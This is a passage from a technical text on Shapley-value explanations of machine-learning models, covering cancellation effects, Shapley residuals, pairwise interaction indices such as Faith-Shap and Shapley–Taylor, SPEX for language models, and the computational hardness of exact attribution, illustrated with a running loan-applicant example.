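The comparison with the average is a larger part of the problem. If we compare her only with men who applied to department A, her gender gets −10 and the department gets 0. An auditor who already suspected discrimination would choose this comparison. Other auditors would have no reason to look further if they saw only the final zeros, but they could still find it by following Merrick and Taly's advice to look at the spread of attributions across individual reference cases, where the attribution to gender ranges from −10 to 10.

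### Credit for an inactive part of the model

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) also warns of this "cancelling effect" and traces it to the choice of value function, v. When v measures how much of the variation in outcomes a set of features explains, adding a feature can't lower v, so no contribution is negative. When v is an expected prediction, adding a feature can raise or lower it, so positive and negative contributions can cancel.

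Another example shows the opposite error, in which features get credit although the model doesn't use them for the record in question. A model returns x1 + x2 if a fifth feature, the switch, is negative, and x3 + x4 if it is positive. All features are independent and average zero, and the switch is positive half the time. Take a record with x1 = x2 = 0.2, x3 = x4 = 1 and a negative switch. The output is 0.4, and changing x3 or x4 would not affect it.

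The dividend of x3 alone is 0.5, because the model uses x3 half the time when the switch is unknown. Learning that the switch is negative cancels this, so x3 and the switch have a joint dividend of −0.5. Splitting that equally between them leaves x3 with 0.25. The same calculation gives x4 another 0.25, x1 and x2 only 0.15 each, and the switch −0.4. The two features the model did not use for this record get more credit than the two it added up.

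Giving each joint dividend entirely to the feature that the switch controls would fix this. Then x1 and x2 would get 0.2 each, and every other feature would get zero. But the switch would get no credit for determining which formula applied, and an analyst would have to know which feature was the switch.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of the result for models that divide the feature space into boxes and use a weighted sum in each box. They suggest that it extends to common neural networks, which are also linear within each region, although the regions are generally not boxes.

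R-LOCO, an alternative to Shapley values, measures how much the prediction error for each record grows when a feature is left out. It then groups records with similar patterns and gives each record its group's average pattern. In tests on the switch model, which compared the two features each method ranked highest other than the switch itself, R-LOCO chose features from the active formula 97% of the time, compared with 41% for Shapley values.

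The 41% figure is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. The exact attribution of each feature is three quarters of its value if it is in the active formula and one quarter if it is in the inactive one. The features in the tests were spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the active features should fill about 80% of the top two places. The example reveals a fault, but the test seems to exaggerate it.

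Amoukou and Brunel point out that if a model multiplies x2 by the sign of x1, R-LOCO's error patterns are the same whether x1 is positive or negative, so the method can't separate the two cases unless it also records the direction of the errors. Its scores also measure lost accuracy rather than shares of a prediction, so they can't replace an attribution for someone who wants the shares to add up.

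### Shapley residuals

In 2021, Kumar and colleagues proposed reporting attributions together with a measure of what they leave out, called Shapley residuals. A single number per feature describes a game completely if the game is additive, meaning that each feature contributes the same amount to every coalition it joins. All joint dividends are then zero. A feature's Shapley residual measures how far it is from contributing the same amount to every coalition.

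To define it, picture the coalitions as the corners of a cube, with an edge wherever one feature joins a coalition. Write the contribution of feature i on each edge where it joins, and write zero on every other edge. Call this list of numbers ∇ᵢv. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, some game has exactly these numbers as the differences between its corners. Otherwise, we look for the game vᵢ whose differences ∇vᵢ come closest, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared errors. The mathematicians Stern and Tettenhorst had shown that the total value of this best-fitting game is the Shapley value of feature i. The residual is the part that doesn't fit:

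$$r_i=\nabla_i v-\nabla v_i.$$

With two features, the length of the residual is half the difference between a feature's two contributions. Our applicant's job adds 10 points if it joins first and 15 if it joins second, so its residual has length 2.5. In the admissions example, being a woman adds 5 points in one order and subtracts 5 in the other, so the residual has length 5 even though the attribution is zero.

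Dividing each residual by the Euclidean norm of the list of contributions makes residuals comparable across models. This gives 0.14 for the job, 0.22 for savings and 0.71 for gender, which is the highest value possible with two features. In the model x1 + 2·x2·x3, the residual is zero for x1 but not for x2 or x3 individually. The residual for x2 and x3 as a set is also zero, which shows that they interact only with each other.

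Under the conditional value function, residuals also depend on correlations between features. Kumar and colleagues consider the model x1 + 3·x2 for the record (1, 1), where the features have averages of zero, equal spread and correlation α. Both residuals have length 2α, although the model is a plain sum. A large residual is therefore a reason not to read the attributions as the effects of changing the inputs, but the analyst can't tell from it whether the model or the data is responsible.

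They tested the idea on a public dataset of 20,560 records about whether an office was occupied. They trained a small decision tree on two features, the hour of the day and the light level, and it separated occupied from empty rooms almost perfectly. For a record at hour 10 with a light level of 320, the tree gave a 0.01 probability that someone was there, compared with an average of 0.24. The four values were:

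| Features present | Expected probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| Light | 0.40 |
| Hour | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.01 |

Learning the light level first raises the probability by 0.16, but learning it after the hour lowers the probability by 0.24. The attribution for light is the average, −0.04, which makes light look almost irrelevant even though the large residual for such records shows that it matters. This happened in a tree with only two features, which suggests that cancellation doesn't need an elaborate or contrived model.

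Calculating residuals requires the value of every coalition, which Kumar and colleagues say limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. They also didn't test whether people make better decisions when they see residuals, and they acknowledge that residuals may be as hard to interpret as Shapley values. A residual can give someone a reason to distrust an attribution, but it doesn't show what to believe instead. For a model with few features, the dividends would be more useful, and they can be calculated from the same coalition values.

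### How much is lost in practice

With ten features, Shapley values compress 1,023 dividends into ten numbers, which can lose information. How much this matters depends on the size of the joint dividends. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that nothing is lost when the model is a sum of functions of single features. This holds however nonlinear the functions are and, under the marginal value function, however the features are correlated. If the model is nearly additive, the loss is small, because no feature gets more than half of any joint dividend.

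A set of explanations can also reveal interactions that a single explanation does not. At the first branch, the job gets 12.5 points for applicants who have savings and 7.5 for those who don't. In an additive model, it would get the same attribution in both cases. An analyst who plots the attributions for many applicants would notice the difference, but an applicant who receives only her own explanation has nothing to compare it with.

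Trained models are often far from additive. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest predicting income from census data relied on interactions among many features at once. *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) looked for interactions in networks that classify images, judge the sentiment of text, analyse DNA or work on graphs, and found them in at least 94% of the cases examined for each model. Simple local approximations predicted the models' outputs better when they included the interactions.

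Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measured the size of interactions more directly by comparing a feature's effect when it joins first with its effect when it joins last. For our applicant's job, these effects are 10 and 15 points, so 5 points come from interaction. Across several real datasets and six types of model, interactions made up 42% to 79% of the explained effect.

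These percentages come from only ten predictions for each combination of dataset and model. They also overstate how much of a Shapley value comes from interactions, because Oh's measure counts a joint dividend in full for every feature involved. By that measure, interaction makes up a third of the job's effect, but it accounts for only 2.5 of the 12.5 points in the job's attribution, or a fifth. Even allowing generously for this overstatement, most of these models would be hard to call nearly additive.

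Oh also tested whether features with similar attributions act in similar ways. In random forests trained on four datasets, Oh sorted features by whether they acted independently of the others, were strengthened by them, duplicated them, or were switched off or reversed by them. Among pairs of features with the same sign and attributions within 10% of each other, 45% to 57% fell into different categories. The exact share means little because the categories depend on a threshold for what counts as a relevant effect, but the result comes from trained models rather than a few contrived formulas.

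The same work illustrates this ambiguity with two small models, each with two yes/no features. The OR model returns 1 if either feature is 1. When both are 1, each gets 1/8, as in the "1 OR 1" example. The AND model returns 1 only if both features are 1, and it is explained for a record where only the first feature is 1. In both cases the first feature has a dividend of 1/4 alone and the pair has a dividend of −1/4, so the first feature gets 1/8. Yet that feature would have been enough to guarantee an output of 1 in the OR case, while it made no difference in the AND case because the second feature was 0. The explanations differ only in what they give the second feature, which is 1/8 for the OR model and −3/8 for the AND model.

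The problem is sometimes avoidable for tabular data. Bordt and von Luxburg note that additive models with few interactions can often compete with more complicated ones in accuracy. A bank that trained such a model could show the applicant its few joint terms directly, with 10 points for the job and 20 for having both, without dividing them among the features.

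## Interaction indices as an alternative

A bank that wants to keep a complicated model can change the explanation instead. An interaction index assigns numbers to groups of features as well as to single features. For our applicant, it could assign 10 points to the job, 5 to savings, and 5 more to having both. These numbers are the dividends, and they add up to the 20 points by which her score exceeds the average.

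With two features, the analyst has little left to decide after choosing a value function. Ten features form 1,023 groups, so the analyst normally sets a maximum group size, called the order of the explanation. An explanation of order two assigns numbers only to single features and pairs. If three or more features also have a joint effect, the available indices differ in how they distribute it among those numbers.

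### Crediting a pair

Our applicant's job adds 10 points when savings are absent and 15 when they are present. The difference of 5 points is the interaction between the two. If the features in a coalition T are already present, the interaction of features i and j is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

The interaction between two features, given a coalition T of other features, is positive when each feature adds more after the other has joined T. Because the interaction can change with T, an index has to average it over coalitions, just as the Shapley value averages the contributions of a single feature.

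Owen proposed the oldest such average in 1972, and Grabisch and Roubens extended it to groups of any size in 1999. It is now called the Shapley interaction index. To compute it for a pair, tie the two features together so that they join as one, put everything in random order, and average the interaction over the coalitions that come before the tied pair:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

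For single features, the index is the ordinary Shapley value. But these values already add up to the total, so including the numbers for pairs makes the sum too large. Our applicant would get 12.5 points for the job, 7.5 for savings and 5 for the pair, a sum of 25 points when there are only 20 to explain.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains why this index has several rivals. The four Shapley axioms extend naturally to groups. Efficiency, for example, requires that the numbers for all single features and groups sum to the total, and the dummy axiom gives zero to every group that contains a dummy feature. The four axioms allow only one rule for single features, but they allow many once groups of two are included, so each index needs a further condition to single it out.

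Grabisch and Roubens dropped the efficiency requirement and required recursion instead. Under recursion, a pair's interaction index must equal one feature's Shapley value when the other feature is always present, minus that same feature's Shapley value when the other is always absent. In our applicant's case, job has a Shapley value of 15 when the other feature is present and 10 when it is absent, so the index is 15 − 10 = 5.

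Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values, where n stands for the order, restore efficiency by correcting the single features. At order two, pairs keep their Shapley interaction index, and each feature gives up half of the number of every pair it belongs to:

$$\phi_i-\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}I_{ij}.$$

This turns 12.5 and 7.5 back into 10 and 5. The correction is repeated at higher orders with other coefficients, chosen so that the values always add up to the correct total.

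*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) keeps efficiency but changes the treatment of pairs. At order two, a single feature gets only what it adds to the empty coalition. A pair gets its interaction at the set of features that precede both members, averaged over all orderings. The name refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point and collects everything else in a remainder. The extra axiom, interaction distribution, applies to games that have a nonzero value only when every member of some group is present. It forbids assigning any of that value to smaller groups inside it, unless they are of the largest size the index covers.

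Faith-Shap, the index that Tsai and colleagues propose, treats an explanation as a prediction. If we add up the numbers of all the single features and pairs inside a coalition, together with v(none), we should get roughly that coalition's value. Faith-Shap chooses the numbers that minimise the sum of squared errors over all coalitions, subject to being exactly right for the empty coalition and the full one. A coalition of size s among n features has a weight proportional to

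$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

which favours very small and very large coalitions. With single features only, this regression produces the Shapley value. For higher orders, Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index of this regression type that satisfies all four extended axioms.

### Three features that matter only together

The indices are simplest to compare on a game whose value is 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. The only accurate description assigns 1 to the trio, but an explanation of order two can't include a trio.

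Under the Shapley interaction index, a pair interacts only if the third feature is already present. The pair joins as a unit, so the third feature comes first in half of the orders and each pair gets 1/2. Under Shapley–Taylor, the two members of the pair join separately, so the third feature comes before both in only a third of the orders and each pair gets 1/3. The table also includes the four-feature version of this game, in which all four features must be present.

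| Index, order two | Three features: each single | Three features: each pair | Four features: each single | Four features: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |

Each of the last three rows sums to 1 in both games, while the Shapley interaction index sums to 5/2 in the first game and 3 in the second. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree for three features only because the game is so small, and they differ in the four-feature columns.

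The Shapley axioms determine a unique attribution for single features, but not for pairs. An analyst who reports interactions "with the Shapley axioms" could defensibly give a feature either 0 or −1/6 for the same game and value function.

The −1/6 is hard to interpret because no feature in this game ever lowers the value of a coalition. It arises because Faith-Shap assigns 1/2 to each pair, although a pair on its own is worth nothing, and the negative values offset this. With Faith-Shap's numbers, the predicted value is −1/6 for a single feature and −1/6 − 1/6 + 1/2 = 1/6 for a pair, so each of these predictions is off by 1/6. Shapley–Taylor predicts the single features exactly but predicts 1/3 for each pair, and its sum of squared errors is twice as large. Faith-Shap is therefore better here for predicting the values of coalitions, while Shapley–Taylor is better for showing what a feature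 does by itself.

### Arguments between the indices

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index exaggerates interactions. In a model that adds three yes/no features and then a bonus c for having all three, they expect the bonus to be divided equally among the three pairs, c/3 each. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. If we then adjust the single features' values so that all the values sum to the total, as n-Shapley values do, each feature gets 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is above 6. (They print 1 − c/3, which doesn't add up to the total.) The size of the exaggeration depends on the model, so an analyst can't fix it by rescaling. If a model outputs 1 when all n features are present and 0 otherwise, the pairs' values sum to n/2 instead of 1.

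Their other example is a majority vote among three features, where v is 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. Shapley–Taylor gives 0 to each single feature and 1/3 to each pair, which fits the intuition that a majority depends on combinations of features. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both give every pair 0, and Faith-Shap gives each single feature 1/3, as if the features didn't interact.

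These zeros come from cancellation. When the third feature is absent, the other two make a majority only together, so their interaction is 1. When the third is present, either of them is enough and the other is redundant, so their interaction is −1. The average is zero. In the admissions example in the previous section, the effects of a single feature cancelled in the same way, which gave a woman's gender an attribution of zero. An interaction index reveals this kind of cancellation in single features, but its own values for pairs can also cancel.

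Tsai and colleagues reply with an example against Shapley–Taylor. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.1 through friction, so all eleven produce 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as if people helped one another. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the true values of 1 and −0.1. If the friction is 0.2, all eleven together produce nothing, and Shapley–Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair, even though five of them would produce 3 units. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which add up to about 2.8 for a group of five.

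This is a strong case for Faith-Shap when the middle-sized coalitions matter. But there is also a reason for the positive sign that Shapley–Taylor gives, since one person alone produces nothing and two together produce 1.9. Any single number for a pair has to combine that initial benefit with the later friction, and the indices weight the two differently.

### The value function matters here too

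An interaction index needs a value function, just as the Shapley value does. With two features, the pair's index is its dividend, which we saw change from 5 to 20 to −15 for our applicant. When everyone at the bank has either both a job and savings or neither, the conditional value function gives the pair −15, while the marginal value function gives it 10.

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which presents a method for estimating Shapley values and interactions, follows the common practice of interpreting positive interactions as complementarity and negative ones as redundancy. But the applicant can't tell from the sign whether the redundancy is in the data or in the model. Her interaction of −15 reflects redundancy in the data, although the model itself adds a bonus for the combination.

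*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes this in terms of axioms. With the marginal value function, the Shapley–Taylor index always gives zero to features that the model ignores, but with the conditional one it may not. The same is true of the Shapley value.

Data can also affect interactions indirectly. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most of the influential feature pairs in a random forest that predicts Boston house prices were substitutes. For instance, when both features lowered the predicted price, their interaction raised it. They suspect that correlations between features cause this. They replaced absent features with a single average value, so the correlations could affect the interactions only through what the forest had learned from them.

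### When an index recovers the model

Dividends belong to one record, but they can also be seen as functions of the record. Take the loan model at the first branch, and write s1 = 1 for an applicant with a job and −1 for one without, and s2 likewise for savings. The dividends of all four kinds of applicant then fit one formula:

$$f=10+10\,s_1+5\,s_2+5\,s_1s_2.$$

For an applicant with a job and no savings, this gives 10 + 10 − 5 − 5 = 10, her correct score. Statisticians call such a sum a functional decomposition. It splits the model into a constant, a function of each feature, a function of each pair of features, and so on. A model that includes only functions of single features is a generalized additive model, and one that also includes functions of pairs is a generalized additive model of order two.

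The bank's original formula, 10·x1 + 20·x1·x2, is another decomposition of the same model. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that decompositions and value functions correspond one to one, provided that v equals the model's output when all features are present and depends only on the values of the present ones. The bank's formula corresponds to the value function whose baseline is an applicant with neither job nor savings. Statisticians had long known that a model with interactions has many such decompositions, and the dispute over absent features is therefore a dispute over which one to use.

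The decomposition also shows when the indices agree. If a model has no joint effects among more than k features, n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap of order k all equal the terms of the decomposition. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this for the marginal value function whether or not the features are correlated, and for the conditional value function if the features are independent. In the three-feature game, the indices disagree at order two only because an order-two explanation has no term for the joint effect of all three features. At order three, they all assign 1 to the trio and 0 to everything else.

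Recovering the interaction terms makes single-feature values easier to interpret. With ordinary Shapley values, the job gets a value of 12.5 for an applicant with savings and 7.5 for one without. At order two, it gets 10 for both, and the pair's term contains the difference. Bordt and von Luxburg show the same effect for a classifier that predicts income from ten features in census data. In their plot of ordinary Shapley values for age, the values varied widely among people of the same age. The spread shrank as the order increased, and at order ten the points lay on a single curve.

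The drawback of interaction indices is the number of terms. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs, so an explanation of order two has 210 numbers, and including trios would add another 1,140. Neither list fully describes a random forest that relies on interactions among many features at once, like the one in the census study.

High-order terms are also hard to estimate because each combines many coalition values, which are averages over a sample. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, whose output depends on a chosen set of features jointly but not on any smaller subset of them. With enough samples, they could precisely estimate an interaction among three features. They could detect an interaction among seven, but couldn't estimate it precisely even with a million samples. With too few samples, they found spurious interactions among smaller groups of features, so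 an analyst might report sampling noise as a real effect.

### Groups that don't overlap

Sivill and Flach's Shapley Sets, introduced in the previous section, keeps the list short by putting each feature in only one group. In the three-feature game, it assigns a single value of 1 to all three features as a group. This describes the game accurately, which no index of order two can do.

The algorithm finds the groups by testing whether two sets of features, A and B, interact. It compares what A adds when B is present with what A adds on its own, and treats a difference above a small threshold as an interaction. It begins by testing one feature against all the others together. If they interact, it splits the others in half, tests each half, and keeps halving until it has found the feature's partners. It then tests the enlarged group against the remaining features. The number of tests grows roughly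 as n log n in the number of features, far more slowly than the number of coalitions.

Since the finished groups don't interact, each group's number is its value minus v(none). This equals the group's Shapley value if we treat whole groups as players, so the four axioms hold for groups.

The groups depend on the value function. Under the conditional value function, features linked in the data end up in the same group even if the model uses only one of them. This helps with copied columns. In the additive model 10·x1 + 2·x2, a copy of x2 would join x2 in one group with a single attribution of 1, instead of taking half of x2's credit. But in the original loan model, savings interact with the job as well as with their copy, so all three columns would form one group that gets the full 20 points. In a model where most features interact, the method may return one large group whose attribution is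 just the total.

### Long texts and large models

Much of the recent work on interactions concerns language models, whose inputs can have hundreds of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) illustrates why pairs of words matter with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words assign positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails", although each is negative by itself. SPEX instead assigns the positive sentiment to the pair.

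Earlier tools could handle only about 20 features because they list every possible group of features up to the chosen size. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes several estimators available in shapiq, a software library for Shapley interactions. Some average over random orders or samples of coalitions. KernelSHAP-IQ solves a regression with a term for every group, so it becomes impractical as the number of groups grows.

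Faith-Shap's regression was already a saving. Tsai and colleagues explained a classifier of movie reviews with 15 words each, and a model of bank customers with 17 features. They counted how many evaluations each index needed before the average squared error of its pair values fell below 0.001:

| Index | Movie reviews | Bank customers |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
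| Shapley interaction index | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Part of Faith-Shap's advantage comes from the estimator, because Faith-Shap was estimated by regression and the other two indices from random orders. KernelSHAP-IQ has since extended regression to the Shapley interaction index.

SPEX scales to about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It hides different sets of words, records the model's output each time, and looks for a short formula that reproduces the outputs. The formula is a Fourier transform, whose terms depend on whether a group of words has an even or odd number of members present. SPEX chooses which sets to hide using an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals. Each important interaction then produces a recognisable pattern in the outputs, from which the algorithm can identify the words involved without trying every group.

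An analyst can convert the result into any of the indices. For our applicant, the transform gives 18.75 for the empty group, −6.25 for the job, −3.75 for savings and 1.25 for the pair. Multiplying the two single terms by −2 gives the Shapley values, 12.5 and 7.5, and multiplying the pair's term by 4 gives its interaction of 5. With more features, the conversions also use the terms for larger groups, and the analyst again has to choose between Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and the other indices.

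Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews and two question-answering datasets. They hid random sets of words or sentences and measured fidelity as R², the share of the resulting variation in the model's output that an explanation predicts. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score features individually. On short inputs, it did about as well as the best existing interaction indices.

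Finding interactions still takes a lot of computation. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls to find interactions of up to five features among 100. Their method, ProxySPEX, reaches the same fidelity with about a tenth as many calls. It relies on a pattern they found in sentiment analysis and image captioning. When a large group of features had a strong interaction, more than 80% of the subgroups with one feature removed did too. Boosted decision trees learn this kind of structure easily, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the model on partly hidden inputs and then extracts the interactions from the trees.

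Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than lasso regression on single features. Lasso's fidelity levelled off as the number of model calls grew, while that of ProxySPEX kept rising. Both were fitted to the same inputs with words hidden, so this is good evidence that interactions account for the difference. The comparison with SHAP is less informative. Butler and colleagues cite an R² below zero for SHAP, which is worse than always guessing the average output, but their test hides each feature half the time. SHAP was not fitted to inputs with half the words missing, because the regression behind the Shapley value gives most weight to coalitions with very few or very many features present.

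All these scores measure how well an explanation predicts the value function, so if hiding part of a review makes the model behave strangely, a faithful explanation reproduces that behaviour. SPEX and ProxySPEX can also miss interactions that don't fit their assumptions. SPEX can fail if many interactions matter at once. The trees in ProxySPEX do poorly when a large group has a strong Fourier term but the smaller groups inside it don't, for instance if the output depends only on whether an even or odd number of three particular words are present.

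Interactions proved useful for pruning a language model, a task that didn't require anyone to interpret them. Attention heads are the components of the model that move information between words. Butler and colleagues treated the heads of Llama-3.1-8B as features and looked for ones to remove. Models pruned with ProxySPEX answered more history questions correctly than models pruned with lasso.

### Can people read the result?

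Some interactions between words are easy to understand, but scores for single words can't express them. In a review containing "I have Never forgot this movie", Tsai and colleagues found that "Never" and "forgot" each counted against a positive verdict, but their interaction was 0.818 in its favour. In a negative review that called something the "only good element" of a film, "only" and "good" were each positive, but their interaction was −0.375.

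Other interactions are harder to interpret. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that "A" and "crisp", the opening words of a review, had an interaction equal to 48% of the total change in the model's score. They suggest that "crisp" counts for more at the start of a review. That may be right, but the size of the interaction doesn't establish it. They also used an attribution method to select influential words and then looked for interactions only among those, so they could have missed the interactions of a word whose positive and negative effects cancel.

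Kang and colleagues give the example of a trolley problem changed so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini, a language model from 2024, was wrong 92.1% of the time, rejecting the statement that you should not pull the lever. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which led Kang and colleagues to suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar puzzle. This hypothesis is more specific than what SHAP provides, and rewording the puzzle without those words could test it.

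Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with human judgments using questions from the HotpotQA dataset, where annotators had marked the sentences needed for the answer. SPEX's top interactions contained more of the marked sentences than those of Faith-Shap or a related index. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations list which passages matter but not how they combine, so agreement with them doesn't show that people think in terms of the interactions SPEX reports. It also doesn't show that a reader would understand the output. Kang and colleagues concede that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are "more difficult to parse" than scores for single features.

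Interaction explanations are hard to use partly because they are long. ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to keep its fidelity on reviews and captioned images. That is a tiny fraction of the possible groups, but far more than a loan applicant would read. Showing only the largest few terms makes the explanation easier to read, but their values no longer add up to the total.

Bordt and von Luxburg offer a compromise, a chart with one bar per feature. Each bar is divided into the feature's own effect, its equal share of the interaction in each pair it belongs to, its share for each trio, and so on. The segments, some of which may be negative, sum to the feature's Shapley value. Our applicant would see a bar of 12.5 for her job, made up of 10 and 2.5, and a bar of 7.5 for savings, made up of 5 and 2.5. She could tell, without reading a longer list, that some of her credit came from a combination.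 With more than two features, however, the chart wouldn't show her which other features were involved.

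## The cost of exact computation

We computed each of the loan applicant's attributions from four values of v, one for each coalition. Twenty features have about a million coalitions, and an image of 196 patches has about $10^{59}$. A computer that evaluated a billion coalitions per second would need about $10^{50}$ seconds for the image, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old.

The number of model runs needed for each coalition depends on the value function. With a single baseline, one run gives v(S). The marginal value function averages over reference records, so 100 records require 100 runs per coalition. For twenty features, that is about 105 million runs, or 29 hours if each takes a millisecond.

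The conditional value function adds a third computational burden, because the analyst must first learn how the absent features are distributed given the present ones, and this distribution differs from coalition to coalition. Chen and colleagues compare several ways to learn it. She can assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which gives the conditional distributions by formula, but the assumption may be badly wrong. She can train a generative model to fill in the absent features and average the original model's output over many fillings. Or she can train a surrogate, a second model that predicts the first one's output from incomplete records and needs only one run per coalition. Researchers can reuse the generative model, but not the surrogate, to explain other models of the same data. The accuracy of either method is hard to judge, because nobody knows the true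 conditional averages outside simple artificial examples.

Sampling can cut down the number of coalitions, but it does nothing for a badly learned distribution.

### Counting problems in disguise

For some models, an algorithm can find the exact Shapley values without going through every coalition. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is #P-hard ("sharp-P-hard") if an efficient algorithm for it would also let us efficiently count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, such as dividing a list of whole numbers into two piles with equal sums. (NP-hardness is the corresponding notion for finding out whether a solution exists.) Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists expect that there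 is none.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when features are independent, computing Shapley values and computing the model's average output are equally hard, up to polynomial extra work. One direction of the proof is easy because the attributions sum to the model's output for the input being explained minus its average output. Subtracting that sum from the output therefore gives the average.

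The other half is more surprising, because it extracts information about exponentially many coalitions from a few averages. The Shapley formula weights a coalition only by its size, so the total of v over all coalitions of each size is enough. At the bank's first branch, these totals are 10 for the empty coalition, 20 + 15 = 35 for the single features and 30 for the pair. We can find their sum by tossing a coin for each feature, keeping our applicant's value on heads and drawing a value from the bank's applicants on tails. The resulting record has a job with probability 3/4 and savings with probability 3/4, so its average score is 10·3/4 + 20·9/16 = 18.75. The coin tosses make all four coalitions equally likely, so the sum of the coalition values is four times this average, and 4 × 18.75 = 75 = 10 + 35 + 30.

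A biased coin gives a different weighted sum of the same three totals. With n features, n + 1 different coins give enough equations to solve for the total at each size. To get the job's attribution, the analyst runs this procedure once with the job set to 1 and once with it set to 0.

The average output is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression, even if every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The proof uses the problem of counting the ways to divide a list of numbers into two piles with equal sums. Each feature decides which pile one number goes into, and the logistic curve is made so steep that the output is almost 1 when the first pile's sum exceeds a threshold and almost 0 otherwise. The average output is then almost equal to the share of divisions that pass the threshold. The shares for two thresholds, one just below half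 the total and one just above, differ by exactly the share of equal divisions. Computing the average output of neural networks built from such curves is at least as hard, since each of their neurons is a logistic regression.

The result applies to the probability that a logistic regression outputs. If a bank explains the log-odds instead, the model is a weighted sum, and each marginal attribution is a weight times the feature's distance from its average. The choice of output can therefore determine whether exact computation is easy or intractable.

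Dependence among features makes Shapley values based on the conditional value function hard to compute, even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues considered naive Bayes distributions, in which the features are connected only through one feature that influences all the others. For these distributions, the computation is NP-hard even when the model just returns that one feature's value. It is also #P-hard in general when the analyst uses the dataset itself as the distribution and averages over matching records. Any single v(S) then takes only one pass through the data, so the difficulty lies entirely in combining the coalitions, because different coalitions match different sets of records.

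### Which combinations are feasible

In concurrent work, Arenas and colleagues found a large class of yes/no models for which we can compute exact Shapley values efficiently if the features are independent. These models are circuits of "and" and "or" gates with two restrictions. The inputs to an "and" gate never share a feature, so we can multiply their probabilities. At most one input to an "or" gate can be true at a time, so we can add them. We can therefore compute the model's average output in a single pass through the circuit.

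Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended the comparison to the other value functions. The table combines their results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues. "Hard" covers NP-hard, #P-hard and similar problems. "Dependent" means the distribution is a dataset or a hidden Markov model, which generates features in sequence from an unobserved state.

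| Model | Baseline or marginal | Conditional, independent features | Conditional, dependent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Decision tree | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that outputs a sum or average | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that outputs the winning class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard | Hard |

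The two kinds of tree ensemble differ because Shapley values are additive. If an ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, the analyst can explain each tree separately and add the attributions. This doesn't work if the ensemble reports only which class won the vote, because that output isn't a sum of the trees' outputs.

In the first three rows, the choice between marginal and conditional replacement also determines whether exact computation is feasible. This is one practical reason the marginal value function is popular, but it does not affect which of the two value functions answers the applicant's question.

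### What TreeSHAP computes

Exact computation is feasible for trees because each record ends up in only one leaf. An algorithm can go through the leaves and determine which coalitions lead to each, instead of going through the coalitions.

Suppose the bank's programmers write the loan model as a tree that splits on the job and then, if there is one, on savings. Its leaves give 0 points for no job, 10 for a job alone and 30 for both. We compare our applicant with someone who has neither. A coalition leads to the 30-point leaf only if it contains both the job and savings, so each feature gets 15 points from this leaf. A coalition leads to the 10-point leaf only if it contains the job but not savings. For this leaf, the job adds 10 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, averaging 5. Savings add nothing if they join first and subtract 10 if they join second, averaging −5. The totals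 are 20 for the job and 10 for savings, as in the earlier comparison with this reference applicant.

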